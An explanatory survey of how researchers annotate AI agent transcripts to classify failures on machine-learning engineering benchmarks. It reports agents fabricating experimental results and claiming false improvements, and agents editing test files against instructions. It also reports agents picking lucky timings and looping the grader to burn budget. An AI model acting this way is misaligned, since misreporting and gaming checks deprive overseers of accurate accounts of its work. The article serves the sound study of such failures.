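# Annotating agent transcripts to classify failures on machine-learning engineering tasks

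## What an agent's transcript records and what counts as a failure

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building models that predict well or run fast. It involves preparing data, writing training code, running it, reading the resulting metric and changing something before the next attempt. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. Benchmarks report a score for each task, but an agent that never got its code to run can receive the same score as one that trained a good model and then saved the predictions in the wrong format. To tell such failures apart, researchers read the agents' logs, label what went wrong and sort the labels into a failure taxonomy, which is a set of failure categories with rules for assigning them.

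A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of that run: the messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their outputs and, where the evaluators kept them, the files the agent produced. Many papers call the transcript a "trajectory" or "trace".

### How a run proceeds

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes a working cycle that still fits most agents. At each step, the agent uses its memory of the run and the current state of its working folder to produce a rationale and an action. The environment executes the action, which may change the files, and returns an observation. The agent adds the exchange to its memory and starts the next step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the agent reads the task description and the starter training script, then edits the script, for example to raise the learning rate. It runs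 the script, reads the accuracy after each pass through the data, and decides what to edit next. The cycle repeats until the agent submits a final answer or reaches the limit on actions or time.

The evaluators store every action, response and observation, along with a snapshot of the working folder after each action. The snapshots let a reader score, for example, the half-finished solution at step 20 and check whether steps 21 to 50 made it better or worse, instead of relying only on what the agent printed.

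A newcomer can misread the rationales because the scaffold partly shapes them. The scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, control loop and stopping rule. The one that Huang and colleagues built requires the model to write a reflection, a research plan, a fact check and a thought before every action. They included the fact check because, in early experiments, the model often claimed improvements from code it had never run. The prompt at each step includes the task description but only the last three steps, so an annotator who reads the transcript from the start has information at step 30 that is no longer in the model's prompt.

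### The five parts that can fail

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and traces each item to the component that produced it. For machine-learning engineering, it helps to separate five components.

| Part | What it does in a run | What it leaves in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the reasoning and chooses the next action | Messages, plans, code, the arguments of tool calls |
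| Scaffold | Builds the prompts, trims the history, decides when to stop | Instructions, truncation notices, retries, the reason for stopping |
| Tools | Carry out single actions, such as a file edit or a shell command | Return values and error messages |
| Environment | Supplies the machine, data, packages, time limit and hardware | Killed processes, missing files or packages, timeouts |
| Grader | Turns the submission into a score | A score or a rejection, if the evaluators log it |

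A model's mistakes come with paragraphs of text and are easy to quote, while a fault outside the model may leave only one line or a gap in the transcript. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) lists several such gaps from eight-hour agent runs. The scaffold's message reader had a one-mebibyte limit, so the agent process died silently, hours into the session, when a single command returned a larger training log. The scoring script had a default time limit of 300 seconds, but one task's test set took about two hours to score, so no final score appeared.

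Faults in the environment can look like incompetence in the agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) identifies four competitions, in a 30-task subset of a widely used benchmark, where faults in the data-preparation scripts could make the task impossible or leave it open to cheating. An agent that lacks a necessary data file will try one method after another without success, and its transcript will look like a record of bad modelling. Tools and graders can also be faulty. In τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price, and a type error that made the grader mark correct actions as wrong. A transcript can only suggest possible causes of failure, and controlled comparisons are needed to measure how much of the failure rate each one accounts for.

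### Three benchmarks

MLAgentBench has 13 tasks. Some are classics, such as CIFAR-10 and house-price prediction. Others were recent when the benchmark appeared, such as BabyLM, in which the agent trains a language model on ten million words. In two tasks, the goal is faster code instead of better predictions. Each task has a written description, starter files and an evaluator, and most of the starter code contains a simple working baseline. Huang and colleagues usually allowed 50 actions and five hours per run (30 actions for GPT-4, because of its cost) and ran each agent eight times per task. A run succeeded if the final state of the folder beat the baseline's metric by 10%. The best agent of the time, built on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of its runs.

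*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets a description and data but no baseline code, and has up to 24 hours on a machine with one A10 graphics processor to produce a CSV file of predictions. It can use a tool to check whether the file is valid as often as it likes, but the tool gives no score. Where Kaggle never released the test answers, the researchers split off part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. The grader compares the agent's score with the historical leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold medals by Kaggle's rules. The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

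RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has only seven tasks, each a day's research engineering. The agent starts from a weak working solution and tries to improve it. In one task it has to write a faster routine for a graphics processor, and in another it has to build a language model without division or normalisation layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, count 61 human experts who made 71 eight-hour attempts in the same environments. Raw metrics differ between tasks, so the evaluators rescale them, with the starting solution at 0 and a reference solution at 1. For the graphics-processor task the metric is the logarithm of the running time, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* gives a starting score of 1.56 and a reference score of 0.47. A run that ends at 1.00 therefore has a rescaled score of (1.56 − 1.00) / (1.56 − 0.47), or about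 0.51.

### When a working solution counts as a failure

None of these metrics has a natural threshold for success, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether a classifier with 81% accuracy is good enough or whether it needs to reach 84%.

MLAgentBench counts a run as a success only if the agent achieves a 10% improvement over the baseline, and Huang and colleagues list "small improvement" as an error mode, alongside hallucination and bad planning. An agent that edits the script correctly, trains a better model and submits it in the right format still fails if the gain is 9%. The threshold is harder to meet when the baseline is high. An agent starting from 50% accuracy has to reach 55%, while one starting from 92% would have to exceed 100%. Which model looks better also depends on whether runs are summarized by success rate or by average improvement. Claude 3 Opus had nearly twice GPT-4's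 success rate (37.5% against 19.2%), but GPT-4 had the larger average improvement (41.3% against 26.1%). Huang and colleagues warn that a single task, on finding aircraft contrails in images, dominates GPT-4's average, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model was stronger.

The medal rule in MLE-bench is much stricter, and how strict it is depends on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams and to the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more, so a submission that beats 80% of the human teams is a success in a small competition and a failure in a large one. The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold named AIDE, produced a valid file in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median human entry in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%. Its failure rate was 17%, 71% or 83%, depending on the standard. *MLExpert* (2026) reports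 October 2026 results for a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions. The model beat the human median on 62.1% of tasks and won medals on 37.9%, so about a quarter of its results beat the median but counted as failures under the medal rule, the benchmark's headline metric.

The success threshold determines which transcripts count as failed, so changing it can completely change the breakdown of failure types even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. A problem's failure rate is the fraction of all runs that show it, while its failure share is the fraction of failed runs that show it. For o1-preview, the failure rate of "no valid submission" is 17.2% whatever the threshold. Its failure share is 21% if success means winning a medal, 24% if success means beating the median, and 100% if success means submitting any valid file.

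Rescaled scores avoid the cut-off but have other problems. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer suite in which agents improve an existing piece of engineering, uses a scale much like RE-Bench's but limits it to between 0 and 1, so a run that made things worse gets the same zero as a run that did nothing. The top of the scale is an exact answer for some tasks and an estimate or a target set by the task authors for others, and *OWE-Bench* describes the scores as only a rough comparison of the remaining room for improvement. Scores also depend on hardware. *The Last Human-Written Paper* reports about 0.64 for the official graphics-processor routine on its own machine, compared with the published 0.47, so the unaltered official solution would score about 0.84 instead of 1 on the published scale.

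Some analyses still need to classify each run as a success or a failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the success threshold for each RE-Bench task at the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Unless those human runs all scored the same, some of them also count as failures.

### Symptom, root cause and decisive error

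An annotator can describe a failed run at several levels. The symptom is what visibly went wrong. The root cause is the earlier decision or condition that caused the symptom. The decisive error is the step after which the run did not recover.

The symptom of a failure can suggest the wrong cause. *The Last Human-Written Paper* describes a job that the operating system killed for using too much memory. Agents had declared their work complete early and then run the scoring script in long loops to use up the budget, and each pass claimed memory faster than the machine released it. An annotator might well label this failure "environment: too little memory", but raising the memory limit only reduced the problem. A rule in the scaffold that blocked mass scoring fixed it.

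Several research groups have tried to define the decisive error precisely. *ReCast* (2026) counts a step in a failed run as a decisive error if the run would succeed after replacing that step's action with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged, and running the agent again from there. The earliest such step is the root cause. *HPFA* (2026) uses nearly the same rule and presents the preference for the earliest step as a convention for cases where several steps would each have been worth repairing. *FALAT* (2026) allows for a minimal set of steps, since a run with two independent faults may need both corrected.

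*ReCast* considers only the model's actions as candidates, so a corrupt data file or a scoring bug can never count as the root cause. Its definition also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so it depends on whatever threshold the benchmark uses. *CORRECT* (2025) informally describes a decisive error as one that makes success impossible, but its formula selects the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. An early mistake that the agent could still have fixed later fits the formula but not the informal description.

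### One run, four labels

An invented run shows how much room this leaves. The task is to sort photographs of leaves by disease, under MLE-bench's rules. At step 2 the agent reads the brief, which asks for disease names in the submission file. At step 6 it writes a script that trains a large image model and converts its numeric outputs into names. At step 7 training runs out of GPU memory and crashes. The agent spends four steps looking into memory use and smaller models, then at step 12 writes a new, shorter script that uses a much smaller model and omits the conversion to names. Training finishes with decent accuracy. At step 14 the agent saves a file of class numbers, and at step 15 it submits the file without running the format check, with 19 hours left. The grader rejects the file.

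One annotator writes "submission format error" and points to step 12, where the agent left out the conversion. The predictions were sound, but the file was in the wrong format. A second chooses "skipped verification" at step 15, because coding slips are ordinary and a readily available check would have caught this one. A third chooses "resource misjudgement" at step 6, because the original script would have fitted in memory with smaller batches of images, and the agent would have had no reason to rewrite it. The fourth writes "scaffold: lost context", because the scaffold kept only the three most recent steps in the prompt, so by step 12 the agent could no longer see the brief's format rules or the first script.

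All four annotators have read the transcript correctly. Published rules would not make them agree, because the rules differ. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) excludes errors that the agent later repaired, which removes the memory crash, and treats a missed check as background to the step that introduced the fault, so it selects step 12. The replace-and-rerun test in *ReCast* selects step 6, provided that the corrected run succeeds. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefers the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly and still went wrong, so its answer depends on whether the brief stated how much memory the machine had. If a decisive error must make success impossible, only the submission at step 15 qualifies. None of these rules produces the fourth annotator's label.

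Such disagreement also occurs in real cases. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline for faults in the benchmark itself, and later found that a team at Amazon had done the same. The two teams disagreed on nine tasks.

The cause of the leaf run's failure also depends on the success threshold. Suppose the small model would have beaten the median competitor but missed bronze. Restoring the lost conversion at step 12 would then make the run a success if the threshold is beating the median, but not if it is winning a medal. Under the medal threshold, the strongest candidate for the cause is the decision to shrink the model, which none of the four annotators picked.

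## What benchmark authors found when they read their own runs

The earliest evidence on how agents fail at machine-learning engineering comes from benchmark developers, who ran the agents, read some of the logs and described the patterns they noticed, often in a few paragraphs after the main results. Such accounts are still the most common kind of evidence. Most of them don't use systematic open coding, in which annotators build categories from transcripts by a set procedure.

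### Error modes on CIFAR-10

For *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, the first version of the MLAgentBench paper, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) sorted runs on the CIFAR-10 image task by hand. They had considered asking GPT-3.5 to check each log against questions such as whether the agent got stuck on debugging, but thought a language model would be too unreliable.

Most runs either succeeded or fell into one of four failure groups. In these, the agent invented results or claimed knowledge it did not have (hallucination), could not repair its own edits (debugging), received a prompt too long for the model's context window (token length), or followed a plan that brought no direct progress (bad plan). Bad plans mostly came in the first few steps, and agents had trouble recovering from them.

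A revised version followed in 2024, with newer models such as Claude 3 Opus and a new list of five error modes:

- Hallucination: the agent claims knowledge or results it does not have.
- Bad plan: the agent's plan does not lead to direct progress, for example because it drops parts of the data before finding out whether they are useful.
- Response format error: the scaffold cannot parse the model's reply.
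- Submission format error: the grader cannot use the predictions file.
- Small improvement: the gain is below the 10% threshold.

Debugging and token length are missing from the new list, although the task is the same. The list also mixes proposed root causes, such as a bad plan, with symptoms, such as a small improvement, and a run can easily have both. Response format errors depend on the scaffold, which required every reply to follow a fixed layout with the action's arguments in JSON, a strict data format. The same model might have made no such errors with a more tolerant parser.

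In the 2023 version, Huang and colleagues report that the GPT-4 agent avoided hallucination and debugging problems but failed more often because of bad plans. They compared eight GPT-4 runs with 25 runs for each agent built on Anthropic's Claude 1. The GPT-4 agent also had a tighter limit on actions, so the set-up could explain part of the difference.

The 2024 version has eight runs per agent, so each run changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. With the benchmark's own scaffold, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on CIFAR-10 in five of its eight runs and GPT-4 Turbo in two. This leaves three failed Claude runs and six failed GPT-4 Turbo runs to divide among five error modes. Changing the label on one failed Claude run moves a mode's share of that model's failures by 33 percentage points. A problem that affects a fifth of all runs also has a 17% chance of not appearing in any of the eight.

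The appendix of the 2024 version still reports debugging problems in 40% of Claude 1 runs and hallucination in 20%. These percentages almost certainly come from the 2023 experiments, because they equal exactly ten and five of the 25 runs done then, and neither is possible with the eight runs in the 2024 version.

The individual cases are more reliable than the percentages. In one run, the agent measured a baseline accuracy of 51.80%, raised the learning rate, got 26.35%, and claimed a 10% improvement over the baseline. The model confirmed this claim in the fact check that the scaffold required, so this transcript alone proves that the fact check did not always work.

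In another run, an agent predicting the course of Parkinson's disease reported progress when its score rose from 61.40 to 76.16, but the metric measured error, so higher was worse. Huang and colleagues blame the task description, which had not made this clear. An annotator who read only the agent's messages could have mislabelled the run as hallucination or a bad plan.

The scaffold's memory also affected how agents failed. Agents that kept a research log, a running summary of earlier steps, tended to attempt bigger changes and then get stuck debugging them. On CIFAR-10, Claude 1 without the log could beat GPT-4 with it. Labeling those runs "debugging" records what went wrong, but not how much of the trouble came from the model and how much from the log.

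### What the MLE-bench transcripts showed

The main results of MLE-bench are based on 4,800 runs from 2024. Chan and colleagues briefly discuss what they saw in the transcripts but do not say how many they read.

Agents often failed to produce a valid submission, and the transcripts showed that they did not always use the format checker, even though the prompt encouraged them to. According to the grader's records, the o1-preview agent submitted a file in 98.4% of attempts. Its submission was valid in 82.8% of attempts, so about 16% ended with an invalid file. Nobody counted in how many of those attempts the agent had skipped the checker, and in how many it had used the checker but failed to fix the problem.

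Many runs also ended far too soon. Agents in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and the one from MLAgentBench (called MLAB), sometimes stopped within the first few minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The third scaffold, AIDE, prompts the model repeatedly until time runs out, so its runs could not end that way. MLAB agents also often tried to inspect files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

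Agents in all three scaffolds planned poorly for the hardware. Some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, so the system killed the process and the run ended early. Agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. This is weaker evidence of poor planning, because a model may choose a small network to save time without writing down that reason in the transcript.

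Chan and colleagues limited OpenHands to 100 GiB of memory, although the machines had 440 GB. A job that ran out of memory under OpenHands might have finished under another scaffold on the same machine.

Chan and colleagues also repaired the scaffolds. They gave MLAB a tool for checking submissions, shortened its longest file listings and rewrote the description of its "Final Answer" tool to keep agents from finishing early. In AIDE, they changed the prompts to stress the need for a valid submission file and made the program treat any solution without one as faulty. They do not say which of their observations date from before these repairs, so the early stopping they describe may have prompted the new wording or persisted despite it.

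GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with one graphics processor and 10.2% with two, a difference well within the margin of error. To explain why the second processor didn't help more, the researchers looked through several logs and found no attempt to use it. This explanation is plausible, but it needs more logs than they describe, because showing that agents almost never use a piece of hardware takes a large sample. A single transcript can only prove that something sometimes happens, such as an agent skipping a check.

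### From impressions to counts

Later benchmark papers took the same approach but varied in how much they counted. *ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) tested five combinations of model and scaffold on 30 development tasks, each graded pass or fail. The tasks include downloading a dataset, repairing a broken training script and adding a new component to an existing model. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 15 tasks. No combination passed any of the six tasks that required improving on a baseline's performance.

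That makes 106 failures. Padigela and colleagues describe them in prose, agent by agent, but don't say how many fit each description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ReAct, a simple tool-calling scaffold, kept asking for feedback despite instructions to run to the end. It also handed back control while training was still running, saying the job should finish and reach the target. Gemini 2.0 Flash often left out required output files, and it edited test files while debugging, despite explicit instructions not to. GPT-4o in ReAct ran into indentation errors.

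Because each agent has its own list, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-4o also asked for feedback too often or whether nobody looked for that. One observation is more informative because it includes a comparison. The ReAct agent with Claude correctly prepared a dataset of mislabelled images when that was the whole task, but failed at the same preparation within a longer training job. The model evidently had the skill, so something about the longer job must have caused the failure. This is a single case, but Padigela and colleagues have published the transcripts, so others can look for more.

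*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) counts failures much more extensively. Its seven tasks come from competitions at research conferences, and the agent has to invent a new method inside an existing code repository. The paper analyses 56 runs, eight per task, all by Google's Gemini-exp-1206 in the MLAB scaffold. Where a script crashed, it uses the error name that Python prints, such as ImportError for a module that will not load or ValueError for an invalid setting. These labels require no judgement from the annotator, but they describe only symptoms.

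Wrong tool arguments, often parameter names the model made up, caused errors in 11.5% of all steps. The agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code, and it never fixed a value error, a runtime error or a failed assertion. It did best with GPU memory errors, although those took the most steps to fix.

The 11.5% is a share of steps, so it is hard to compare with a failure rate. An agent that gets an argument wrong in a tool call usually loses one step and can try again. The same figure could come from a few runs that failed after constant tool errors, or from every run losing a few steps and continuing.

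The 17.2% repair rate comes from GPT-4o mini, which classified whether the agent had fixed each error, tried and failed, or moved on, based on the error and all the steps that followed. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Chan and colleagues had used the same model to look for cheating in MLE-bench, where it flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand instead of produced by a trained model. Human reviewers rejected all of those flags. Recognising a repaired error is a different task and may well be easier, but the repair rate needs a similar check.

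The effect of a memory error also depends on the environment. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, running out of graphics memory usually produced an error message that the agent could read and act on. In MLE-bench, running out of main memory could kill the process and end the run. With an equally poor guess about memory, an agent could lose a few steps in the first case and all its work in the second.

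Zhang and colleagues also sort runs into eight levels by score alone. The lowest level is for runs with no valid output, and the highest is for runs that beat the best human entry with an original idea. Level 4, "overfitting", means the agent beats the baseline on the development data but not on the test data. These two scores are not enough to establish overfitting as the cause. Each run submits whichever version did best on the development data, so some apparent gains will be luck, and these would also disappear on the test data.

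### Invented results

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built *MLR-Bench* from 201 open-ended research tasks based on conference workshops. For the experimental stage, they gave ten of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data, not from the experiments it was supposed to run.

A language-model judge identified these cases. Human reviewers caught some too, mostly by noticing implausible numbers in the finished papers. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. The judge found more cases because it could inspect the code and execution logs. Estimates of how often agents invent results therefore depend on which files the annotators examine.

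The sample is small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%. The interval also assumes that the tasks were chosen at random, but Chen and colleagues picked theirs by hand for suitability. Most of the tasks concern the trustworthiness of AI.

In the logs, the agent typically hit a runtime error or a missing software dependency, could not get past it, and generated plausible numbers to complete the report, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. An annotator could reasonably label such a run "fabricated results", after the symptom, or "missing dependency", after the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent has learned to value complete-looking output over correct output, but the logs cannot confirm this hypothesis about training.

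They then separately analyzed 20 papers, one for each of ten tasks from each of two systems that automate research from idea to paper, their own MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2. An untrustworthy paper can result from deliberate fabrication or weak reasoning, so they based their categories on errors an annotator can verify rather than on intent. The four categories are faked experimental results, methods that the paper describes but the code does not contain, incorrect citations, and mathematical errors. Faked results and missing methods each appeared in more than half of each system's papers, and in almost all of AI Scientist V2's. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited work that does not exist.

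Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flagged the errors first, and human annotators then checked the evidence for each flag. This removes false alarms but does not catch errors that both models missed, so the true error rates could be higher. The two models also disagreed sharply when they rated the soundness of the same papers on a ten-point scale. Gemini gave AI Scientist V2 an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

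### How common, and why

The percentages in these papers have different denominators, and several of the lists have no percentages at all.

| Source | What the authors labelled | Runs read | Categories | Agreement on error labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 version | Whole runs on CIFAR-10 | Most of 25 per Claude 1 agent and 8 per GPT-4 agent | Hallucination, debugging, token length, bad plan, success | None reported |
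| Huang and colleagues, 2024 version | Whole runs on CIFAR-10 | 8 per agent | Hallucination, bad plan, response format, submission format, small improvement | None reported |
| Chan and colleagues | No fixed unit | Not stated, from 4,800 | No fixed list | None reported |
| Padigela and colleagues | Each agent's overall behaviour | Not stated, from 150 task results | A separate list for each agent | None reported |
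| Zhang and colleagues | Single steps and errors | 56 | Python error types; fixed, attempted or ignored | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Finished papers, with their code | 20 | Faked results, missing methods, wrong citations, mathematical errors | None reported; review scores only |

Chen and colleagues compared their automated judge with ten experienced reviewers on ratings for qualities such as clarity and novelty. The judge's scores differed from a human's by about as much as two humans' scores differed from each other. Similar scores don't show that the judge and the reviewers found the same faults, because two people can give a paper the same score and disagree completely about what is wrong with it.

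Three teams reported that agents stopped early. Chan and colleagues saw it in MLE-bench, Padigela and colleagues saw it in long training jobs, and Zhang and colleagues noticed runs that submitted early and missed chances to improve. Because the teams used different tasks and several models, there is little doubt that agents of 2024 and early 2025 sometimes quit with time to spare. But none of the three papers gives the fraction of runs in which this happened.

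It is also unclear whether early stopping comes from the model or the scaffold. AIDE prevented it with a loop that kept prompting for improvements, and in ML-Dev-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persisted better with long jobs in OpenHands than in ReAct. These results point towards the scaffold, but ML-Dev-Bench scored each combination of model and scaffold only once per task, so the difference it found could be partly chance.

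Explanations of bad results have the same weakness even when the researchers had the complete code. In one MLRC-Bench task, the agent had to make a trained model forget part of its training data without losing its other abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored −94.7, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the top human entry is 100. Its code first trained the model to do badly on the data it should forget, then retrained it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that separating these phases caused the low score and that pursuing both goals in every update would have worked better, but they don't report running a corrected version.

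## Agent runs compared with human work on the same tasks

When benchmark authors write that an agent planned badly or gave up too soon, they are comparing it with an imagined engineer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) makes the comparison explicit. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and the paper notes that a human researcher might have used all of that time to make improvements. In one run, an agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. This seems to be a fault, but no person attempted the same project, so it is hard to say how many researchers would have found a seventh approach worth trying.

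Records of human work make it easier to tell a fault from ordinary trial and error. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how people worked on Kaggle competitions. In 96.8% of the top competitors' work histories, the score at some point fell below the person's earlier best. An annotator who labelled every drop in score as an error would find one in almost all of these histories.

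*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much each new solution differed from earlier ones in the same run, for agents and for Kaggle competitors. Novelty fell over time in both groups, so an agent that settles into refining one solution may be doing what people do. The agents' solutions differed more from each competition's public notebooks than medal winners' solutions did, but they scored lower. The medal-winning notebooks date from after the competitions closed, when everyone could see what had worked, which probably made them more conventional.

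### How scores grow with time

The simplest comparison gives people and agents the same task and plots their scores against time spent. METR did this with human experts and agents on RE-Bench. Stanford HAI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts on a two-hour budget, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems at 32 hours. The unimproved code scores 0, so the two-hour ratio may be large partly because the humans had barely begun.

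Kwa and colleagues report that the human participants were told to get the best score possible and could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores. Each attempt lasted about eight hours, so the 32-hour human figure must combine several attempts. It doesn't show that one engineer would keep improving a solution for four working days.

The result also depends on which humans take part. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so an agent that looked fast compared with the contractors could look slow compared with the maintainers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found more basic problems in human baselines, including small convenience samples, different test items for humans and models, and no reported uncertainty.

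Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover in *PaperBench*, where agents and people tried to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. They recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers with longer human attempts, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

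The comparison favours the humans in one respect. Three people worked on each paper for a week, then only the best of them continued, and that person's score became the human baseline. The score for o1 was an average over three runs, and its best-of-three score would have been somewhat higher.

Starace and colleagues also read several agent logs. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, writing that the replication was complete or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. None of the agents planned how to use its limited time. Early finishing can't explain o1's plateau in the comparison with humans, because those runs used a scaffold that removed the option to stop. The agent kept working for up to 36 hours and gained little. To find out why, an annotator would need to read the later hours of the run, where an agent may be busy without making progress.

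METR (2026) measures agent and human effort in dollars instead of hours. It ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that human work becomes better value than agent work above a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. The human cost is a rough estimate of about $2,500 of labour per 1% speed-up, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's guesses about the effort behind past improvements.

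The agents' progress also looked better in their logs than it was. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make the training faster, but they had selected lucky timings. When METR measured their final versions again, neither was better than the starting code. A reader who relied on the scores in the transcript would have labelled those runs modest successes.

More recent agents have changed the comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Each participant, human or model, only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so differences in coding skill could not affect the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU.

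Averaged across tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempt. It reached the same score in less than half the computing time, with an estimated human-to-model time ratio of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The early plateau is also becoming less common. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

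Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts and found differences in method between people and Fable 5.1. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway.

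Even with these habits, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as the experts, with a ratio of 1.68 and an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. METR's experience with lucky timings shows how the habits could do damage, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't report how often the missing repeats led the model to a wrong conclusion. The transcripts therefore show that the model departed from expert practice, but not how much this hurt its results.

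None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the human submissions, contained a component that was new to the research literature. Lack of novelty therefore does not distinguish the models from the humans in this comparison.

### How TraceML puts people and agents on one scale

Yan and colleagues compared successive versions of the code to find what agents were doing differently from humans, because scores over time can show only when agents fall behind. They reconstructed 4,465 human histories in 134 competitions from the public version histories of competitors' Kaggle notebooks. Each history had to have at least five versions over at least three days, with at least one score, all before the competition's deadline.

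Agents worked on seven of the same competitions. This paired subset has 430 human histories and 207 agent trajectories, from two scaffolds:

- Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works on one folder in a single loop of editing, running and observing.
- MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate solutions and keeps several branches going at once. Yan and colleagues count each path from the root of the tree to a final solution as a trajectory.

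The 207 trajectories come from only 31 runs. Eighteen were Codex runs, which produced one trajectory each, and seven of these tested a planning prompt. The other 13 were MLEvolve searches, which produced the remaining 189 trajectories. Most of the behavioural comparisons use ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve runs, all with a twelve-hour budget.

The basic unit is a version. For a person, this is a deliberate save on Kaggle. For Codex, it is a recorded state of the code that produced a submission, and for MLEvolve, it is one node in the search tree. Yan and colleagues merged neighbouring versions with identical code, which reduced one Codex run from 1,290 graded states to 16 versions.

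A transition is the change from one version to the next. Language models assigned most of the labels, since there were about 151,000 versions to cover. Each transition has four:

- Action: what the edit does, such as adding a feature, changing the model or combining predictions. One edit can have several actions.
- Intent: the apparent purpose, such as exploration, optimisation or debugging.
- Magnitude: how much of the working code the edit rewrites.
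- Score effect: whether the score improves, stays about the same or gets worse.

One history comes from a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank, in a competition to predict how hard a text is to read. Between versions 13 and 14, the competitor switched to a larger language model and fixed a fault in how the code restored its weights. The error fell from 0.535 to 0.509. The labels record changes to the model and training, with the intents "optimisation" and "debugging". The magnitude label is "micro" because the edit changed little code, even though it replaced the model. Two versions later, after another fix, the error reached its lowest value, 0.4989. The competitor then trained for longer, and the error rose to 0.5062.

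These labels describe how a person or an agent worked, and none of them means "failure". A difference between human and agent work counts as a possible fault only if there is reason to think it harmed the result.

### Where the agents departed from human practice

Codex's mix of broad activities resembled that of top human competitors about as closely as the human groups resembled one another. The differences were clearer in particular kinds of edit and in the order of the work.

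| Measure | Humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions that change direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that return to an earlier approach | 9.1% (top competitors) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Drops in score later recovered | 79.4% (top competitors) | 89.0% | 41.1% |
| Share of activity spent on ensembles | 6.3% | 19.7% | 6.0% |
| Share of activity spent on models and training | 21.9% | 16.8% | 38.4% |

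Yan and colleagues define a pivot as an edit that replaces the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation method. Codex pivoted much less often than people, and MLEvolve much more often. People still pivoted about three times as often as Codex when Yan and colleagues compared Codex with human versions in a similar state.

Each of the three steps after a change of direction was scored +1 for an improvement and −1 for a decline. Humans averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008. The human advantage is small, but MLEvolve's many changes of direction did not improve its results on average by this measure.

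A return is a version that resembles an earlier one more than its immediate predecessor, with something clearly different in between. Top competitors returned in 531 of 5,838 eligible versions, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. At the same rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times, but Codex returned only once and MLEvolve never did. Only a third of the top competitors' histories contain a return, though, so the lack of one in a single run is not evidence of a fault.

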